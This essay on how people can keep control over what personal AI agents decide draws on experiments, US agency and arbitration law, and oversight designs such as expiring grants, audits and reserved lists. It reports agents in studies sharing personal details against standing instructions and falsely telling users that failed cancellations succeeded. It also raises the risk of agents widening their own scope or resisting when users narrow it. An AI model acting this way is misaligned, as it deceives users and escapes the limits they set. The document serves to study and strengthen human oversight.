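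Part of these premiums may reflect pride rather than a wish for control. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control*, find that people like betting on doing well themselves but dislike betting on doing badly, although both bets depend on their own performance. But Owens and colleagues point out that their method may lead participants to overstate their own chances, which would make the measured premium too small.

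People may also be content with very little control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes earlier research in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could influence the result slightly. A provider could exploit this by giving Mara a slider that hardly changes anything. She might feel in charge while the agent decided nearly everything.

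The survey by Wheeler and colleagues suggests that people value some everyday activities for their own sake. Respondents wanted AI to do none of the task in 31.8% of answers about mental health and emotional support, compared with 10.4% of answers about travel. Those who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling also wanted less of it, even after the researchers controlled for trust, expected savings and other factors.

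That association was small. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" was associated with a drop of about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 4, while one extra point of trust in the AI was associated with a rise of nearly 0.5. How much respondents thought a task affected their long-term well-being or identity made no significant difference. However, they were judging hypothetical scenarios and might answer differently after living with an agent for a year.

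### Evidence about the meta-decision

These studies all mainly measure how attached people are to first-order decisions or to the activities themselves. In both economic experiments, participants held the meta-decision throughout. The principals set the level of effort at which they would delegate, and the quiz-takers chose whose answer would count. They paid to keep a project or a bet, but were never at risk of losing the power to choose who would have it.

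The closest evidence comes from people who chose the terms of their own work. In *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating*, some participants deliberately entered a contract that framed poor performance as a loss because they expected it to make them work harder. The study also found that autonomy improved performance separately from the benefit of getting terms that suited the worker. Choosing a contract is one level above doing the work, so this is some reason to think that people care about higher-level choices. But people may work harder under a contract they chose without valuing the choice itself, and none of the participants was deciding what to delegate to software.

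Most participants who played managers in the study by Collins and colleagues gave no sign of wanting an AI's help, but they gave up nothing by keeping the job of allocating. To measure directly how much people value keeping that job, an experiment would have to charge them for it. In the quiz experiment, for example, software could place every bet according to the participant's own estimates, and she could pay to place them herself. She would already get the bets that her estimates favoured, so whatever she paid would be closer to the value she puts on choosing who decides.

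## How law limits a delegate's power over its own mandate

Mara may one day disagree with her agent, or with its provider, about what she has let it do. Courts have long handled such disagreements about human delegates, such as brokers, lawyers and nephews who look after an aunt's money. They mostly ask what the person who delegated agreed to, and seldom which side would divide the decisions better. The examples that follow come from US law. Mara shops in euros, so she presumably lives under other rules.

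### Authority has to come from the principal

In law, *agency* is a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act for another (the principal) and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the case law in "restatements", which courts often follow although they don't have to. Under its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done, based on what the principal has said or done.

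A separate rule, *apparent authority*, protects outsiders. If Mara tells her bank that a cousin manages her savings, the bank may rely on that, and his dealings can bind her even after she has privately told him to stop. Here too, the bank's belief must trace back to something Mara said or did. If the cousin tells the bank that he now runs her pension as well, his statement alone gives him no authority over the pension.

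A human agent therefore can't widen his own authority just by saying so, but he does have to interpret his instructions. Under a section of the Restatement reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, he may do what the principal's words imply and whatever is necessary or incidental to her aims, as he reasonably understands them. His interpretation is reasonable if it reflects a meaning he knows she gives to the words.

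Suppose the cousin is told, like Mara's AI agent, that he may move check-ups but not choose a surgeon. If he knows that Mara considers any doctor who performs operations a surgeon, he could hardly defend booking the dermatologist's colleague as a check-up. If he doesn't know this, the booking would be easier to defend. In both cases he interprets the instructions first, and a court can later decide whether his interpretation was reasonable.

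Mara can still delegate the decision about what to delegate. She could tell her cousin to take on any of her affairs that he thinks he would handle better. He could then reasonably believe, based on her instruction, that she wants him to act on each new matter he picks. Agency law allows an agent to decide which matters to take on, as long as that arrangement comes from the principal.

### Revoking after a promise not to

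According to the American Law Institute, the principal can also revoke the agent's actual authority, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, by telling the agent. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. If Mara gave her cousin the power to sell one fund, under a contract that bound her for two years, she could still take that power back in the third month. She might owe him damages for breaking the contract, but he would no longer have authority to sell.

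Mara can't always revoke a power she has given, and whether she can depends largely on whom it benefits. Say she borrows €5,000 and lets the lender sell her fund if she fails to repay. This is a *power given as security*, and it would be useless as security if she could revoke it the day before the payment fell due. Because the lender holds it to protect its own claim, unless the two have agreed otherwise, her revocation has no effect and the power lasts until she has paid the debt or the lender gives it up. Some shareholders' proxies, which let somebody else cast their votes, can also be irrevocable.

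An agent may still have apparent authority after a valid revocation. That authority lasts until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe in it, so Mara should tell the bank as well as her cousin.

Authority can also end before she thinks of revoking it, if circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude she would no longer agree. If her father fell ill and she was likely to need her savings for his care, her cousin might lose his authority to lock them up for five years, even if she had said nothing. As described earlier, revocation does little for someone who doesn't find out when to use it. This rule helps with that problem, but it still relies on the agent to notice the change and act on it honestly.

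### Powers that general words don't cover

A *power of attorney* is a written grant of authority to act in someone's place, often for a person who expects to become unable to manage her own affairs. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model statute that each US state can adopt. Under it, an agent may do certain things only if the document expressly says so:

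- make gifts;
- create, change or revoke a trust that operates during the principal's lifetime;
- change who receives an account, a policy or jointly owned property when she dies;
- give up her right to survivor's benefits under an annuity or retirement plan;
- use powers that she holds on someone else's behalf;
- pass the agent's own authority on to another person.

States can add refusing an inheritance or other property to the list. A document that lets the agent do everything the principal could do still doesn't authorize the listed acts.

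The drafters explain that these acts put the principal's property and her plans for her estate at particular risk. If an agent sells her house at a fair price, she has the money instead, but if he gives it away, she gets nothing in return. A change of beneficiary takes effect only after her death, when she can no longer object.

*Heir Sues Agent For Adding Beneficiaries To Bank Accounts* (2001), a newsletter article, describes a Nebraska case. Fae Powell gave her nephew Jackie power of attorney over her finances. He arranged for more than $600,000 of her bank deposits to go to himself and other nephews and nieces when she died, although her will left her estate to her sister and others. Most states already required specific permission for gifts, but it was arguable whether this was a gift, since no money would move while she was alive. The uniform act avoids that argument by listing changes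 of beneficiary separately among the powers that need specific permission. It also forbids an agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant to use such a power for his own benefit, unless the document says otherwise. A nephew would therefore need one permission to change the beneficiaries and another to name himself.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws put the safeguard at the moment of the grant for a practical reason. Banks often refused to deal with agents, so the act penalises unjustified refusals and, in exchange, doesn't require banks to investigate the agent. Someone else therefore had to prevent abuse, and the principal could prevent some of it when she signed. On the optional form, she initials each subject she wants to delegate. The form lists riskier actions separately, after a warning. In a survey that drew 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions,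 more than 70% of respondents favoured requiring express permission for gifts.

States have continued to adopt these rules. Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) requires express permission for the same kinds of acts. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) does too, but it also lets a court order replace the principal's permission.

One item on the list, passing authority to someone else, is a meta-decision. An agent with general authority over Mara's savings could choose her investments but couldn't appoint someone else to make that choice.

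### Letting arbitrators judge their own powers

Arbitration is even closer to Mara's problem. Two parties agree to have a private arbitrator settle their disputes instead of a court, and courts overturn the result only in very unusual circumstances. Sometimes the parties disagree about whether a particular dispute belongs in arbitration at all. A *delegation clause* lets the arbitrator decide that question too, and so rule on the extent of their own powers.

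The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Options of Chicago, Inc. v. Kaplan* (1995) arose from the stock market crash of October 1987. Manuel Kaplan, his wife Carol and his investment company owed money to First Options, a firm that cleared stock trades, and all four made an agreement about the debts. The company then lost another $1.5 million. First Options went to arbitration to make the couple pay what the company couldn't. Only the company had signed the document with the arbitration clause. The Kaplans objected in writing, but the arbitrators decided that they had power over the couple and ruled against them.

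The Court separated three questions: whether the Kaplans owed the money, whether they had agreed to arbitrate that dispute, and who had the main say on whether they had agreed. It held that the third also depends on what the parties agreed. If they gave that decision to the arbitrators, courts should largely accept the arbitrators' answer. But courts shouldn't assume that the parties did so without "clear and unmistakable" evidence, and there was none here. The Kaplans had disputed the arbitrators' power before the arbitrators themselves, but that didn't mean they had agreed to accept the arbitrators' answer.

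When an arbitration clause is silent or unclear about which disputes it covers, courts favour arbitration, but when it is silent or unclear about who decides what it covers, they leave that decision to a court. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that people who sign such a clause have probably thought about its coverage, whereas the question of who decides is "rather arcane" and may never have occurred to them. Applying the same approach to Mara would mean reading "handle my appointments" generously, but not as permission for the agent to decide what counts as an appointment.

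### How clear words can defeat the protection

Antonio Jackson signed an arbitration agreement as a condition of working for Rent-A-Center, and later sued the company for discrimination. Under the agreement, only the arbitrator could decide disputes about whether it was enforceable. Jackson argued that the whole agreement was so unfair that no court should enforce it. In *Rent-A-Center, West, Inc. v. Jackson* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the arbitrator should consider that argument.

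The majority treated the delegation clause as a separate agreement inside the larger one. Jackson had challenged the larger agreement but not the clause specifically, so the clause stood. He might have persuaded a court to hear him by arguing that the clause itself was unfair, but that would have been harder to show. For example, he objected to limits on questioning witnesses before the hearing, which could badly damage a discrimination claim that depends on facts but matter much less when the only issue is whether an agreement is enforceable.

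Objecting at higher levels is generally difficult because a sentence about who decides can look harmless by itself. Its effects appear only in the decisions made under it.

Justice Stevens, for the dissenters, compared the majority's approach to Russian nesting dolls and thought it allowed "infinite layers of severability". He argued that if the agreement was as unfair as Jackson claimed, his signature couldn't be clear evidence that he wanted an arbitrator to judge its fairness. The majority replied that the clear-evidence test concerns what the parties expressed, which is separate from whether their agreement is valid. The majority's rule is the law, but I find Stevens more convincing about consent because Jackson had no chance to negotiate.

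### The point at which a court must decide

The U.S. Supreme Court added another level in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Suski* (2024). People who opened accounts with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, accepted a user agreement with a delegation clause. In June 2021, some of them also entered a sweepstake for Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency. The sweepstake's rules gave California's courts sole jurisdiction over disputes about it. When these users sued over the sweepstake, Coinbase relied on the delegation clause.

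The Court listed the layers of dispute, which correspond closely to questions about Mara's agent.

| Layer | In the Coinbase case | For Mara and her agent |
|---|---|---|
| The merits | Did the sweepstake break California law? | Was accepting the dermatologist's colleague a good decision? |
| Whether to arbitrate | Did the parties agree to arbitrate that? | Did Mara let the agent decide that? |
| Who decides whether to arbitrate | An arbitrator or a court? | Does Mara or the agent decide what she let it decide? |
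| Conflicting agreements | Which contract answers the question above? | Do Mara's instructions or the provider's terms answer it? |

The justices unanimously held that a court must settle the conflict between the contracts. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so a court must decide whether the delegation clause still applies before anyone can enforce it. Otherwise the arbitrator would use a disputed power to decide whether that power exists. The Court also said that a party may use the same argument against both the whole contract and the delegation clause, as long as the argument addresses the clause.

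This stops the regress without comparing anyone's competence. The U.S. Supreme Court asked only what the parties had agreed to, even though arbitrators at a stock exchange may well be better than judges at telling which disputes suit arbitration. By the same reasoning, an excellent record wouldn't give an agent power over its own mandate, because the record isn't evidence that Mara gave it that power.

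In a separate opinion, however, Justice Gorsuch imagined a master contract that sent all disputes under present and future agreements to an arbitrator, including disputes about whether to arbitrate. He thought a court would apparently have to leave those disputes to the arbitrator unless the parties later changed the contract. The court would still have to read the master contract to confirm that it said this, but would then have little left to decide.

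### When the delegate is software

These cases suggest four ways to limit a delegate's power over its own mandate: require an express grant for the riskiest powers, require clear evidence before letting the delegate judge its own scope, let the principal revoke the mandate even if she promised not to, and have an outside court decide disputes about it. All four are hard to apply to Mara's agent, because the American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The uniform act also requires the agent to be a person, which includes companies but doesn't seem to include a program.

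The provider, however, is a company, and it could be Mara's agent if it agreed to act for her and under her control, with the software as its means of acting. It would then have a duty of loyalty to her, and a duty to stay within its authority and follow her lawful instructions. The uniform act applies to any signed record that lets an agent act in the principal's place, whatever the record is called, and an electronic signature is enough. One could argue that a settings page on which Mara gives a company control of her savings is such a record. The provider would probably reply that it sells a tool, and that Mara acts for herself when she uses it. If a court accepted that, the rules about agents wouldn't protect her against the provider, and she would have to rely on her contract and consumer law.

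An express-grant rule is the easiest of the four to copy, since software can refuse to act until a particular permission is on file. But the provider designs the page where Mara gives permission, and initialling each power after a warning is very different from pressing one button that accepts everything. When Claude Code offers "Yes, and switch to auto mode", the user's consent is express, but she gives it while thinking about a single command. The agent also has to recognise that it is about to use a listed power. Jackie Powell could at least argue in court about whether a change of beneficiary was a gift, but an agent that classifies such a change as "account maintenance" will make it without checking for permission.

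If the terms didn't say who interprets Mara's instructions, requiring clear evidence would protect her by leaving that power with her by default. A provider could override this default with one sentence saying that the agent determines which tasks fall within its authority. Jackson's case shows how effective such a sentence can be in a standard form contract, though it concerned arbitration, and courts might treat an agent's scope differently.

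It is also uncertain how clear the words must be when they are in another document. Bermann (2020), a law professor, told the Supreme Court that this was unsettled for contracts that merely refer to a set of arbitration rules. In the Ninth Circuit's *Ruiz v. Kelly Services Global LLC* (2026), the company relied on such a reference. The judges noted that the agreement itself had no terms about arbitrating disputes over its own interpretation or enforceability. Mara's provider might similarly refer her to a policy page she has never opened.

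Mara's right to revoke gives her firmer protection if the provider counts as her agent, because nothing in the terms could then preserve its authority after she withdrew it. But if the provider lends her money for purchases, it could take a power to sell her investments as security, and she couldn't revoke that power until she had repaid the loan. She may also find it hard to establish when a revocation took effect. If she tells the software at midnight to stop trading, it isn't clear that the company has notice, and a broker that still accepts the software's login may not know she has revoked its authority.

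An outside court is most useful when the stakes are high. The uniform act lists who may ask a court to review an agent's conduct, so the principal needn't be the one who notices the problem. But most disputes about the scope of Mara's agent concern a sixty-euro order or a moved appointment, and few people would sue over those. The provider's terms may also require her to use arbitration and let the arbitrator decide whether the dispute belongs in arbitration. Even if a judge agreed with her that the dermatologist's colleague was a surgeon, the ruling would come months after the appointment.

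## Arrangements that could keep the choice with the person

Mara can't take every disagreement about a sixty-euro order to court, so she needs limits that take effect before the agent acts and that she can keep up on an ordinary Sunday evening. The five limits below use twelve classes of decision and a two-week wait as examples.

| Arrangement | What Mara does | What it costs her | How it fails |
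|---|---|---|---|
| A reserved list | Lists decisions the agent may never take, in a file only she can edit | The agent's help with those decisions | The agent doesn't recognise a listed decision, or ignores the list |
| Delegation by class | Sets one rule for each of twelve kinds of decision | About an hour a quarter | Her rules only postpone the decision, or the agent files a case in the wrong class |
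| Expiring grants | Renews each decision right or lets it lapse | A few minutes per renewal, and trouble if a right lapses at a bad time | She renews out of habit |
| An independent adviser on scope | Shows her records to someone with no stake in the answer | A fee or a favour, and some privacy | The adviser makes the same mistakes as the agent |
| A waiting period for widening, none for narrowing | Waits two weeks before a wider scope takes effect | Two weeks of whatever the wider scope would bring | The agent takes on more without treating it as widening |

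### An hour a day or an hour a quarter

Suppose the agent makes 200 decisions a day, counting every message it answers and every price it accepts. If Mara spent 20 seconds approving each one, that would take her about 67 minutes a day, or roughly 100 hours a quarter. Reviewing the rules for twelve classes of decisions, at five minutes each, would take her one hour a quarter.

People may approve faster than that. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took an average of 142 seconds to approve or refuse 18 actions by a simulated agent, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, Mara would need 26 minutes a day. But the participants let through 40% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task.

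The hour a quarter is enough only if Mara can judge kinds of decisions without seeing each case. Programmers already work somewhat like this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

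Experts too left the "how" to Claude. One of their instructions typically set off about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, but a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so it may have rated some users as experts because their sessions went smoothly.

This gives some support to delegating by class. However, a transcript is better evidence of who stated a choice than of who influenced it, and the agents in Anthropic's experiment with analysts swayed most of the choices that the analysts formally made. Separating what to do from how to do it also suits software better than family mail. When Mara writes to her sister, the wording may matter more to her than the decision to write. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in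 its details. For example, Mara could approve "move the check-up" without learning which doctor she would see.

### Rules that only postpone the decision

Yan's experiment also tested delegation by class. Its 113 participants, who had no software background, all supervised the same simulated day of email, travel and payments. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Some participants were asked to approve each action. Others had a model that allowed routine actions and passed the rest to them. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

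Participants who set standing rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, 40%, compared with 60% for those asked to approve each action and 54% for those who had the model's help. Only the difference between setting standing rules and approving each action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule returns the decision to the user, and when the agent asked, these participants approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Yan's data don't show why they approved more than the people without rules did. The participants with rules felt about as much in control as everyone else.

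The test put standing rules at a disadvantage in some ways, because the four classes were broad, participants didn't know what cases would come up, and their choices had no real consequences. Rules for particular recipients or amounts might work better, as Yan suggests. But 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" even for private information, where "never" would have blocked every excessive action without blocking any necessary ones.

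Mara's sixty-euro limit saves her attention because it determines in advance what happens to an order. "Ask me about anything medical" requires her to consider every medical case, and she may not review each one well. Some "ask" rules are worth that effort, but twelve of them would bring back much of the daily approval work.

Companies also set delegation rules by class of action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. These classes limit the agent, but because OpenAI defined them, they don't let the user decide which decisions to delegate.

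### A list the agent can't edit or ignore

If Mara keeps her reserved list in the agent's memory, the agent may alter or lose it when condensing an old conversation. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a "user constitution" that records prohibited actions and long-term priorities. Only the user or an authorised human representative can change it.

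An agent can still ignore a list that it can't edit. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 openly available models on simulated booking tasks, with standing instructions that included asking before sharing two named personal details. In 22% of the episodes, the agent sent such a detail without asking. Neither a checklist in the instructions nor a filter that hid promotions and optional form fields solved this. Larger or more recent commercial models might do better, and the best model tested broke the rule in only 2% of episodes. But a simple program that followed fixed rules never broke it and asked no unnecessary questions.

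Where possible, the list should control separate software that can't release Mara's passport number or pay a new recipient until she consents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that 12 of the 21 systems it surveyed enforce rules without relying on a model's judgment. Only five of those are also designed to reduce the user's effort. Applying rules such as "never choose a surgeon" still requires somebody's judgment.

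### Rights that run out and rights that start late

Mara's right to revoke does little for her if nothing prompts her to use it. An expiry date provides that prompt, and if she does nothing, the agent loses its permission instead of keeping it.

Expiry doesn't show her whether the agent has done well, and she could renew twelve rights as carelessly as she approves twelve purchases. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people watched an agent depended partly on how much time they had and how tired they were. She could let the right to buy detergent run for three years and review the one over her savings every year. The renewal page should probably leave her choices blank, since an agent that fills them in is proposing its own scope.

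An agent's right to act could expire in the week a user's father goes into hospital, when she has no time to renew it or do the work herself. Narrowing the right when it expires, for example to keeping existing appointments but making no new ones, would be safer than ending it completely.

The waiting period keeps her from agreeing to a wider scope during that same week. *Babysitting AI Agents* recommends that people oversee changes to the terms of delegation instead of approving single actions, and a delay gives them time to do that. She usually loses little by waiting. In the hundred choices, letting the agent allocate gained three right choices a year, so a two-week wait would lose about 0.12 of a right choice. If she needs help sooner, she can approve individual bookings without giving the agent a lasting right to make them.

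When Mara narrows what the agent may do, the change should take effect at once, because a delay would leave the agent with a right she no longer wants it to have. The one exception might be a short delay that she agrees to in advance for her savings, in case she panics when markets fall.

When Mara limits what her agent can do, she should also check that the change took effect. In Liu's tests, platforms sometimes obstructed an agent trying to cancel a service. In 184 of the 440 such cancellations that failed, the agent told the user it had succeeded. If Mara withdraws her agent's access to her savings, she should confirm with the bank that the access has ended.

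### An adviser who makes different mistakes

An adviser from a rival company may have no stake in Mara's current provider and still share her agent's errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that $k$ models are worth is

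$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

At the same correlation, Mara's agent and one rival model would be worth about 1.4 independent opinions. Errors on questions about her scope might be more correlated than errors on sentence pairs, or less. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation on a different task, but ten models were still worth only 3.5 independent ones, and choosing models from different families didn't remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too.

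Mara's sister would probably make different mistakes, but she would have to read Mara's records and might be wrong about money. It may be better to consult her occasionally than always. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments with people who received AI advice. Always showing people a second opinion made them less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. When people could choose when to ask another person, they sometimes avoided bad advice without also rejecting good advice. This works only if people know when they need help, and they often lack that metaknowledge.

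### When the agent sorts the cases

Mara can't sort 200 decisions a day into classes herself. If the agent sorts them, as with the dermatologist's colleague, it still controls much of the allocation, even though she wrote every rule.

Yan tested a model that sorted software tools by their likely consequences from their descriptions alone. Under a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden class and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending its least confident judgments to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because it was confident in many of its wrong judgments. When it sorted ten difficult tools repeatedly, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs.

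Suppose 2% of the roughly 18,000 decisions in a quarter, or about 360, belong to classes Mara has reserved. If the agent misses 14% of those, it makes about 50 decisions that she meant to make herself.

A random audit could help. At the end of the quarter, software that the agent doesn't control draws 60 decisions that the agent made alone. Mara puts each one in a class before she sees the agent's label, which takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. If the agent misfiled a share $p$ of its decisions, the probability that she finds at least one is

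$$1-(1-p)^{60}.$$

| Decisions misfiled | Out of 18,000 | Chance that the audit finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 95% |
| 1% | 180 | 45% |
| 0.28% | 50 | 15% |
| A single decision | 1 | 0.3% |

The audit detects frequent misfiling well but can easily miss rare mistakes. If Mara finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that the agent misfiled under 5% of its decisions, but that could still be hundreds of decisions. She would do better to sample where mistakes matter most. If all 50 misfiled decisions were among the 600 that involved a clinic, checking 60 of those 600 would almost certainly catch at least one. Software could find the 600 by the clinic's address, without relying on the agent's labels.

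The person should also sample the decisions the agent sent to her. If it wrongly keeps decisions about as often as it wrongly sends them to her, it is probably just careless. If nearly all its mistakes give it more to decide, she should reduce its scope, whatever the cause.

The audit can't cover decisions that left no record, and Mara may lack the information to recognise a mistake in those it does cover. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent's coding work. They ran tests and inspected its output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Mara could miss an error in an entry that reads "check-up, Tuesday, 10:00" in the same way, unless the audit also includes the clinic's original message.

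### Schrage's charter and escrow

Most of these arrangements assume that Mara wants the same thing in the evening as she did in the morning. *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, a 2026 MIT working paper by Schrage, starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a person contains competing selves. An agent that obeys the latest instruction serves whichever self gave it.

One of two tools Schrage proposes is an *Agent Charter*, a set of standing instructions about what the agent should do, what it should question and when it must ask permission. His sample charter, for a finance chief, forbids the agent from assuming that the latest instruction overrides commitments the person made deliberately. When the two conflict, the agent has to show what has changed.

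With *Reflective Escrow*, the agent completes a task but holds back the result until the person submits a revised instruction. The revision must change an assumption, a success criterion, a constraint or a trade-off, not just the wording. Schrage intends this only for consequential conflicts, and most actions go ahead as usual.

Suppose Mara's charter rules out any fund she can't sell within a year, and at midnight she tells the agent to buy a five-year fund. The agent would prepare the purchase, show her the earlier rule and wait for her to say what has changed. She might answer that her father's care will cost less than she feared. Giving a reason takes more thought than tapping "yes" and creates a record she can review later.

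The escrow has some weaknesses. If Mara is happy with the result, she has to invent a change or ask the agent to write one for her. The agent also decides which conflicts are consequential and whether her revision is genuine, so she would be giving it another kind of meta-decision. And if the agent can hold her to earlier commitments, it might resist when she tries to take a right back, so changes that narrow its authority should be exempt from the escrow.

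Schrage acknowledges that people may not want this much self-measurement, and that constant deliberation could reduce their agency. He recommends the approach only for important decisions. He reports no test of it, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where he is a fellow, describes it as theoretical.

### Handing over the choice and getting it back

All of these arrangements can make Mara's results worse. She gives up the agent's better allocation and spends an hour a quarter on the rules. An agent may also be able to predict what she would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a model that matched users' own permission choices 94.4% of the time on its high-confidence predictions. But the study also found that people still tend to grant too much access, and a model that copies their choices copies that fault too.

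Checking an agent's work can save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming the agent's work partway through a task cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred this to checking only at the end. The experiment tested checks on work in progress, so it doesn't show that reviewing the scope of the delegation saves more time than it takes.

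Mara may reasonably prefer to let the agent allocate everything, even if reviewing the scope would benefit her. Her father is ill, she dislikes settings pages, and she may have better uses for the hour. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want it to do more of the task. Forcing such people to manage twelve classes would override their choice about how to spend their time.

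To keep that choice reversible, she could give the agent the power to allocate for a year at a time, after which it returns to her unless she renews it. A provider could defeat this with an "always renew" button, so the list of decisions reserved for her has to include changing the expiry date, ending the arrangement, and editing the list itself. She might add a few irreversible decisions, such as locking up her savings for five years. Any new limit she places on the agent's powers also needs to take effect immediately.

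The other arrangements do less to let her reverse her preference. An independent adviser can tell her when to take the choice back but can't do it for her. The two-week wait protects her only before the handover. She wanted to avoid rules for twelve classes, though a saved copy of them would give her somewhere to start if she changed her mind.

She would also need records that she or another company's agent can use, and enough practice to take over the work. She might stay in practice by managing her own savings for one month a year. If she is too ill to decide when the year ends, the power shouldn't return to the agent by default. She could name her sister on the list to hold it until she recovers.
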